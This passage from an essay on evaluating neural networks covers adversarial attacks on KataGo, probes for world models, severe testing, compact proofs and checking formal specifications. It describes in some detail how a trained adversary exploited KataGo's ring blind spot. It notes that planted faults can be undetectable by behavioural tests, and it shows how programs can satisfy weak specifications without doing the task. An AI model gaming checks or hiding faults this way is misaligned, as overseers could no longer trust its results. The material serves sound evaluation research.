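All these tests depend on a person choosing what to change. A computer can instead search for inputs on which the model fails. The best-known result of such a search comes from the board game Go.

A game-playing program's record depends on the opponents it has met, so its score can mislead even though winning is the task. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, had learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could look up what KataGo would do in any position, but had no access to KataGo's weights.

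The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). KataGo had trained under those rules, but one could still dismiss the result as a quirk of them. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

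They repeated the attack on the patched version and got a more troubling result. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won over 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

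The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. People have since used the strategy against other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

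KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up patterns from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

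| Defence | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 47% | 4,096 |
| More ring positions (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Still more, including newer attacks (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |

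The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter such positions. The defences helped somewhat. The version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds beat the earlier adversaries nearly every time, and at deeper search it was harder to attack than the original. But it seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common, which a human novice picks up quickly.

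Whether this makes KataGo specious again depends on the task. It plays superbly against people who play normally, so it serves a professional who uses it to analyse games. If it were meant to beat every legal opponent, it would be specious. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes such cases without forcing a choice. He says a system understands something to the degree that it has a compact internal model of real regularities that supports reliable predictions. He argues that networks often achieve this only in patches, with methods that work locally but never combine into a few general principles. He calls this fractured understanding, and it fits KataGo, which can judge almost every group of stones except a ring.

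The search found the flaw without any explanation of how KataGo works. Afterwards, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring position with those on a position that differed by a single stone, and found that a few units in one layer responded very differently. Researchers can use this to decide where to look, but it doesn't explain the misjudgement.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because it may not have gone on long enough. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it every day, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw. The nine-round version had withstood eight earlier adversaries, but a new one beat it using less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that version. Anyone who reports that a model survived an attack should therefore say how much effort the attackers spent and whether they could adapt to the latest defence.

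In Go, an adversary can only make legal moves, but a program that searches for altered X-rays can change any pixel. It will almost certainly find an invisible change that reverses the diagnosis, as researchers have with image classifiers of all kinds, so finding one would hardly help the radiologist tell a genuine model from a specious one. She would learn more by limiting the search to changes that occur in hospitals, such as a tilted patient, a longer exposure or a different pacemaker.

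### What the model learns next

What a model learns from a few new examples can also show that it is specious. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler accurately predicted the paths of the planets using ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those paths from a law of gravity that could also be used to answer many other questions. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law.

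Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for systems it hadn't seen were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then used a test called an inductive-bias probe, which briefly trains copies of the model on many small, artificial tasks to see how the copies generalise from a few examples.

The researchers first have to propose a world model, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$. In the board game Othello, $x$ is the list of moves so far and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. Two lists can lead to the same board. Each artificial task $D$ gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, and shows the model 100 examples. If $\hat m_D$ is what the model has learned from them, two scores compare its answers on pairs of new inputs:

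$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The first score measures how far the model treats different sequences of moves that lead to the same board alike, and the second measures how far it treats different boards differently. A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect first score but the worst possible second score, so the researchers need both. On both scales, 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

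For orbits, the state is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained copies of the model on 100 simple functions of this state and compared them with a learner given the true state directly. The model matched this learner poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

A more concrete test had the model learn the force on a planet. Newton's law says

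$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions, on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance entirely. For the learner with the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law every time. The five formulas probably shouldn't be read as five laws inside the model, since a formula search returns something even for bad predictions. They do show that the predictions were bad.

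The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 the orbits of five planets and the force at ten of 450 points, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but this test was much smaller, and newer models may do better.

Transformers that had learned to predict legal Othello moves almost perfectly did badly on the probe, but the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

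| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy at learning which colour has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained on Othello games first | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

Training on games lowered the second score but made the model far better at learning a new task about the board. The trained model must have learned something useful that the probe's small random tasks didn't reveal. Among models trained on games, those with higher probe scores tended to learn better, though the comparison covered only five types of network.

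Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to draw the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Their plausible explanation is that the Othello models had kept as much of the board as they needed to name legal moves, which was all their original training required.

### Kepler without Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated the cause of the orbit result. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training, neighbouring tokens were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the model had learned only a rough map of space, which wasn't accurate enough to calculate the distances needed to work out gravity.

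They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, with ordinary numbers as coordinates, and varied how many past positions each received as input. Then they used linear probes to check what the activations contained.

| Past positions visible | How well probes recover the force ($R^2$) | How well they recover the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

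A network given two positions represents what Newton's law requires. A network given 100 predicts better and seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. The probes show only that the information is present, but that information changes with the number of visible positions, which suggests that the networks use it.

A Keplerian network would probably do poorly on a test for Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues describe its approach as little more than memorising the training data. That seems too harsh, because Kepler's ellipses are a real regularity and apply to planets he never saw. The network is genuine if the intended task is to predict orbits, but it becomes specious if someone wants to use it for spacecraft that fire their engines.

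The inductive-bias probe thus tests only for an understanding of the task that somebody has specified in advance. If the radiologist's model relied on an alien concept, it would fail a probe for any medical theory she could write down. She could still use a modest version of the test. She could take 100 scans in which a cloudy lung and a portable scanner always go together, train a copy of her model on them with a new label, and then try it on scans that have only one of the two. If the copy's answers follow the scanner, the model picks up scanner noise more easily than cloudy lungs. That would be a reason to suspect the original, although it might not use the noise for its diagnoses.

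### Two readings of one neuron

Sometimes a translator returns an account of a model, but another account fits equally well. Lee and colleagues give an imaginary example from translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" must be masculine (*el doctor*) or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose *el*. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, a bias its makers may want to remove. Or it may respond to men, in which case the model is only following Spanish grammar.

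The two readings make different predictions only for sentences unlike those in the training data. Switching the neuron off cannot distinguish the readings, because both predict that *el* will then disappear.

| Sentence mentions | "Doctor" reading | "Man" reading |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who is a woman | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
| A nurse who is a man | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |

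If the neuron is active for both sentences, neither reading is right, and the neuron may respond to both doctors and men. Lee and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is fit to act on only if it predicts what happens under conditions that differ from the training data. They also require claims to be falsifiable and results to be reproducible, and they judge that none of four common families of interpretability method yet meets all their standards.

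The same procedure works when the accounts are only guesses. The radiologist can guess, without a translator, that her classifier is detecting either cloudy lungs or portable scanners. To find out which, she needs some scans of cloudy lungs from fixed scanners and some of clear lungs from portable ones.

### Tests that could have gone badly

According to Mayo, in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in the claim. A severe test is one the claim would probably fail if it were false. Accuracy on held-out scans is not a severe test of whether the radiologist's model is genuine, because a specious model would very likely pass too.

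Mayo discusses work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that deep networks have hardly ever undergone severe tests as models of the human mind. Many researchers infer from similar performance that networks recognise objects much as people do. In one kind of experiment, people and networks learn to sort objects whose category depends on how their parts are arranged, and both do well on new objects. The experimenters then swap the upper and lower parts. People change their answer, but the network doesn't, because it had learned which parts belonged to each category, and that was enough to sort the earlier objects.

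In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers describes a more recent dispute about Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted people's choices better than established psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. Every comparison used held-out data from the experiments, but Bowers and colleagues changed the experiments themselves. Given a list of digits to remember, Centaur could often repeat 256 of them, whereas people manage about seven. It could also respond correctly in a millisecond, or in any other time they asked for.

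Bowers says the journal that had published Centaur declined the critique, partly because Centaur's makers had never called it a theory or claimed that it would hold up in extreme situations. That defence works if Centaur is a tool for forecasting ordinary experiments, but not if people want to learn about human memory from it, since limited capacity is one of the best-known facts about human memory. Bowers blames the lack of severe tests on reviewers, who in his experience prefer studies that find similarities between networks and people. He is a party to the dispute, but if he's right, the published record makes networks look more human than they are.

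How severe a test is depends on which alternative explanation for the model's score it is meant to rule out. Trying the classifier at a new hospital with the same portable scanners is a severe test of whether it relies on corner labels, but won't reveal whether it relies on scanner noise. The radiologist could list the ways her model might have reached its score without detecting pneumonia, and check that a model using any one of them would fail at least one of her tests.

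### What passing cannot rule out

Her results would apply only to the exact model she tested. If the hospitals retrain the classifier next year, even on the same scans, she will have to repeat her tests, because the new version could score the same and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem, which is called underspecification.

She can also use this variation to choose which scans experts should check first. If ten copies trained from different random seeds disagree on a scan, the training data didn't determine the answer for it. Agreement proves less, because all ten may have learned the same easy shortcut.

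Her list of alternatives will never be complete, either. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57, and invented an operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of test results, and some of them give a wrong answer on the next input. Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125, though by quus the answer is 5. Kripke wanted to know what makes it true that she meant plus all along, which is a harder question than testing has to answer. The Go program KataGo came close to being a real case, since it judged groups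 of stones well until they formed a ring.

People trust calculators despite this doubt because a factory is unlikely to make one that computes quus. Testers of neural networks likewise have to assume that training produces some functions far more often than others. Vafa and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this need precise. If every function were equally likely to have generated the data, no learning method would do better on average than any other. People know which functions training tends to produce mostly from the faults they have already found, so new faults can still surprise them, as the ring attack surprised even Go professionals.

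The assumption is least safe when someone wants the tests to miss a fault, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted faults are provably undetectable by any efficient test of a model's behaviour.

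## Can a machine check what a person cannot follow?

A proof can cover every input a model might meet, unlike a set of tests, and a computer can check each step without a human reader. If the radiologist had an account of her classifier that a computer could check, she could learn that the account was true without following it. She could then tell a model whose workings nobody can follow from one with nothing to follow, such as a huge table of memorised answers.

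### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a toy task. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. On average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible lists. The researchers then turned an explanation of how the networks work into a proof of a lower bound $b$ on accuracy:

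$$b \le P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(M(x)\text{ is correct}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the network and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, which gives every list equal probability. The crudest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists and count the correct answers. That gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and would work just as well on a table of memorised answers. A real explanation of how the network works should allow a shorter proof.

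The explanation is that the network gives each number in the list a weight and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Each step up in size multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates. Gross and colleagues used the way the network averages to prove that it gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. For [50, 12, 7, 31], these include [50, 12, 12, 31] and [50, 7, 7, 31]. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by treating all numbers well below the largest alike and assuming the worst about them.

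| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of some sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof assumes the worst case for the network's performance, so a poor explanation only lowers the bound. The method can therefore grade explanations from any source, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes, including in principle one that a machine wrote and nobody can read. The grade depends on how short the proof is and how tight the bound is, and improving one tends to worsen the other.

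### Perfect networks with a guarantee of zero

A network never matches an explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the small leftover differences, which look like noise. Suppose a thousand errors of 0.01 each enter a sum. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But without information about how they combine, a proof must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three matrices that the network multiplies together. The true error in the product was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They call such errors structureless, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't accumulate.

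Later proofs have covered harder toy tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described one layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each unit in the layer computes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the areas. This description let them bound the layer's error without trying every input.

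Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounts for both teams' observations. To test it on a network, their program builds an ideal version that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins. It then bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. Where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the right answer.

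The networks' mean accuracy, measured directly, was 100 per cent. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. Proofs based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. The researchers examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did not work as the new explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in their understanding.

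A guarantee of zero for a perfect network resembles the radiologist's blank result. Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't treat a worthless bound as strong evidence against it, because they may have been too pessimistic when turning the explanation into a proof. The proof was a more demanding test than the earlier team's interventions in this case, because when Wu and colleagues repeated some of those interventions on a network that the earlier explanation couldn't fit, the results still pointed the same way as before.

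For all these proofs, people had to work out an argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary method that covers several layers. The proof treats the dictionary's components one at a time and counts any interaction between them as error. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the error was too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, though the bounds were informative within single layers. Training the dictionary to reduce interactions helped: in one layer, keeping only the strongest component at each unit preserved 63 per cent of what the full dictionary recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary dictionary. Nobody has yet produced a useful compact proof for a model anywhere near the size of the radiologist's.

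### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the first compact proofs, is looking for explanations that a machine can check but need not be proofs. Its hope of finding them rests on what it calls a no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman gave a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

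He considers circuits that turn a string of $3n$ bits into another string of the same length, with a different output for every input. When $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about a thousand such outputs. It would be an astonishing coincidence if there were none.

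The conjecture is that a single fast checking program $V$ exists with two properties:

- For every circuit $C$ with this strange property, there is a reasonably short text $\pi$ such that $V$ accepts $C$ and $\pi$ together.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, $V$ accepts no text at all.

The text $\pi$ serves as the reason. It only has to point to something that random circuits hardly ever have. It doesn't have to prove the property, since $V$ may accept a few circuits that lack it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true, finding $\pi$ could be hopelessly difficult.

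If something similar holds for neural networks, there is a checkable reason why the radiologist's classifier does so much better than chance, even if no human could follow it. But the reason might be that the classifier relies on the hospital's label. A specious model's success needs explaining as much as a genuine one's, so the principle could establish that an explanation exists, but she couldn't use it to determine which kind of model she has.

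ARC has also tried to explain very small networks completely. *AlgZoo* (2026), by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one of these, which has 32 weights and takes three numbers. Despite substantial effort, it does not fully understand another, which has 432 weights, takes ten numbers and is right about 95 per cent of the time.

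ARC can test this network on as many new lists as it likes, so nobody suspects that the network succeeds only because the test is flawed. "Second largest" is also a familiar concept, though the network may compute it by steps that have no familiar name. So researchers can fail to explain even a tiny network that mostly does a simple, well-defined task. AlexNet has more than 100,000 times as many weights, so we should expect them to fail to explain a network of that size whether it is genuine or specious.

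The conjecture is only that reasons exist, so continued failure on the small networks wouldn't refute it. Such failure would suggest that people can't reliably find the reasons, which would be nearly as bad as a refutation for anyone who wanted to use them. A disproof would be more serious, because some computations could then have striking properties for no reason that anyone could check.

### A weak checker and a strong prover

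A hospital that buys a model may not have its weights and may have few patients to test it on. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether a company with far more data could convince such a customer that its model was good, even if the customer didn't trust it. In an interactive proof, a prover with great resources answers questions from a verifier with few, and a dishonest prover almost always fails to convince the verifier of a false claim. AI debate is a related method in which a second system helps the judge.

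Let $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ be the share of patients that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $H$ the family of models to which it belongs. The hospital wants to know whether

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le \inf_{h'\in H} L_{\mathcal{D}}(h') + \varepsilon,$$

that is, whether $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model in the family. It can estimate the left side from a modest sample of its own patients. The right side is harder. A model that is wrong about 15 per cent of patients might be the best possible or a poor effort.

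For example, suppose each model is a cut-off on one blood marker, and patients at or above it count as ill. The company points out that 10 per cent of all patients are ill with a marker below 40, and another 10 per cent are healthy with a marker above 60. Any cut-off of 40 or more misses the first group, and any lower one wrongly flags the second. So every cut-off is wrong about at least 10 per cent of patients, and one that is wrong about 12 per cent is within 2 percentage points of the best. To confirm this, the hospital only has to check the two percentages on its own patients, without needing to know how the company found them.

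Goldwasser and colleagues proved that checking a model that combines many cut-offs takes far fewer samples than learning one. For another family of models, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, but the verifier needs only random examples. They also found a family for which checking takes nearly as many samples as learning, so a prover hardly helps. All three families are much simpler than deep networks.

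The guarantee concerns the hospital's own patients and their recorded diagnoses. This is an advantage over cryptographic proofs that a company trained the model as promised, because those proofs can't detect bad training data. But a model that relies on the corner label can still pass if the label predicts pneumonia among the hospital's patients.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematics is the clearest case where people can know a result is correct without understanding why. In 2016 three computer scientists used a computer-generated proof of about 200 terabytes to settle a question about colouring whole numbers. No person could read it in a lifetime, but a program could check it. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq work on the same principle, so a mathematician can rely on a checked theorem even if its proof is unreadable.

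On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web. If a mathematician can't follow one of these, the argument may be correct but too hard for her, or it may be mistaken, much as the radiologist's model may be genuine or specious. If there is a Lean proof, she doesn't have to judge this from the argument, but she still has to read the theorem and its definitions to check that the proof establishes what the manuscript claims.

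### What the checker never sees

A checker compares a proof with a formal specification, but it has no access to what the specification's writer wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order.

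One benchmark pairs English requirements with formal specifications, some of which don't match. In one pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the specification describes removing the last. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, all 182 defective pairs passed verification. These pairs were damaged on purpose and required to pass, so the result isn't an error rate, but it does show that passing verification is no evidence that a specification matches its requirement.

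In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in software projects and tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 fixed them. One issue concerned a chart that cut off part of its data. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the chart's bounds and each bound to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous, nearly empty chart could be proved correct.

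| What the model received | Issues fixed, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the code and which parts to change | 88.2% |
| The issue, the code, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Proving its code against its own specification did not help the model, but a correct specification helped a good deal. In a separate test, language models audited specifications that Claude had written, and only 56 per cent passed. The most common fault, in 42.5 per cent of them, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue called for. Such specifications were usually right about the functions they described but placed no limits on others. These verdicts are language models' opinions, and Ma and colleagues call them evidence rather than proof.

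The hidden tests had a similar weakness. Auditors found that 134 of the 425 fixes that passed them in the first row behaved differently from the known correct fix on at least one input. Some of these differences may be harmless, if the issue did not specify how the code should behave there.

A specification can also copy a program's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models an English requirement and a program that might be faulty, and asked for a formal specification to check the program against the requirement. Some faulty programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the fault or because it described what the program did instead of what was required. Checking programs this way was worse at predicting whether they met their requirements than having a model reason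 about the code in ordinary language.

A formal specification is therefore another surface criterion. A program can meet it on every input without doing the intended task. The program that returns an empty list is specious in the same way as a classifier that reads the hospital's label. Suppose someone proved that the radiologist's classifier agreed with the recorded diagnosis on 94 per cent of scans drawn from the distribution $P$. The proof would be just as valid if the classifier read the label.

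### Checking the specification

People would usually have far less to read in the specification than in the model or the proof, but even trained readers did badly in the MIT experiment with formal plans for capture the flag. Amster and colleagues therefore tested a form of translation. One language model puts the specification into English, and a second compares this English version with the requirement without seeing the specification. The first model is not shown the requirement, for the same reason that Pfungst kept his questioners from seeing the cards. When the researchers did show it the requirement, the method caught 6 to 9 per cent fewer of all the defective pairs.

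They compared this with showing one model both texts and asking whether the texts match. The score is the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of defective pairs rejected.

| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with advice on what to look for | Blind translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
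| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, blind translation caught 88.4 per cent of the defects, while the single model with advice caught 95.9 per cent. Someone who worries more about accepting a specious specification than about wasting time on false alarms might prefer the simpler method there. The advantage also shrinks with better models. In a variant where the second model saw the specification too, the strongest judge did about as well with a single look and the same advice.

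Ma and colleagues used other checks to build their specifications. The original faulty code had to fail verification, as did most versions of the correct code with one small deliberate change. Language models also tried to write wrong programs that would pass. The resulting specifications were good enough that, when the model could work from them, nearly every fix that passed the hidden tests also passed verification. But the researchers already had the correct fix for every issue, and the radiologist has no classifier known to be genuine to use in the same way.

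One can also write the specification twice, from different sources, and look for a contradiction. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has one language model formalise a programming task from its description and another formalise the task's tests. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system proved a contradiction in up to 51.1 per cent of cases. When both used GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 per cent of cases, compared with 39.8 per cent for a language-model judge that gave only an opinion. However, it was undecided more often than the judge and raised false alarms on 6.0 per cent of sound tasks, compared with the judge's 2.3 per cent.

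A contradiction between two formal texts counts against the task only if both texts accurately represent their sources. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful, although Lean had accepted all 60.

These remedies require a specification. A person can notice that the specification for a sorting program is missing a condition and add it. But the radiologist has no full specification to correct, because nobody can write her classifier's intended task as a property of pixels.
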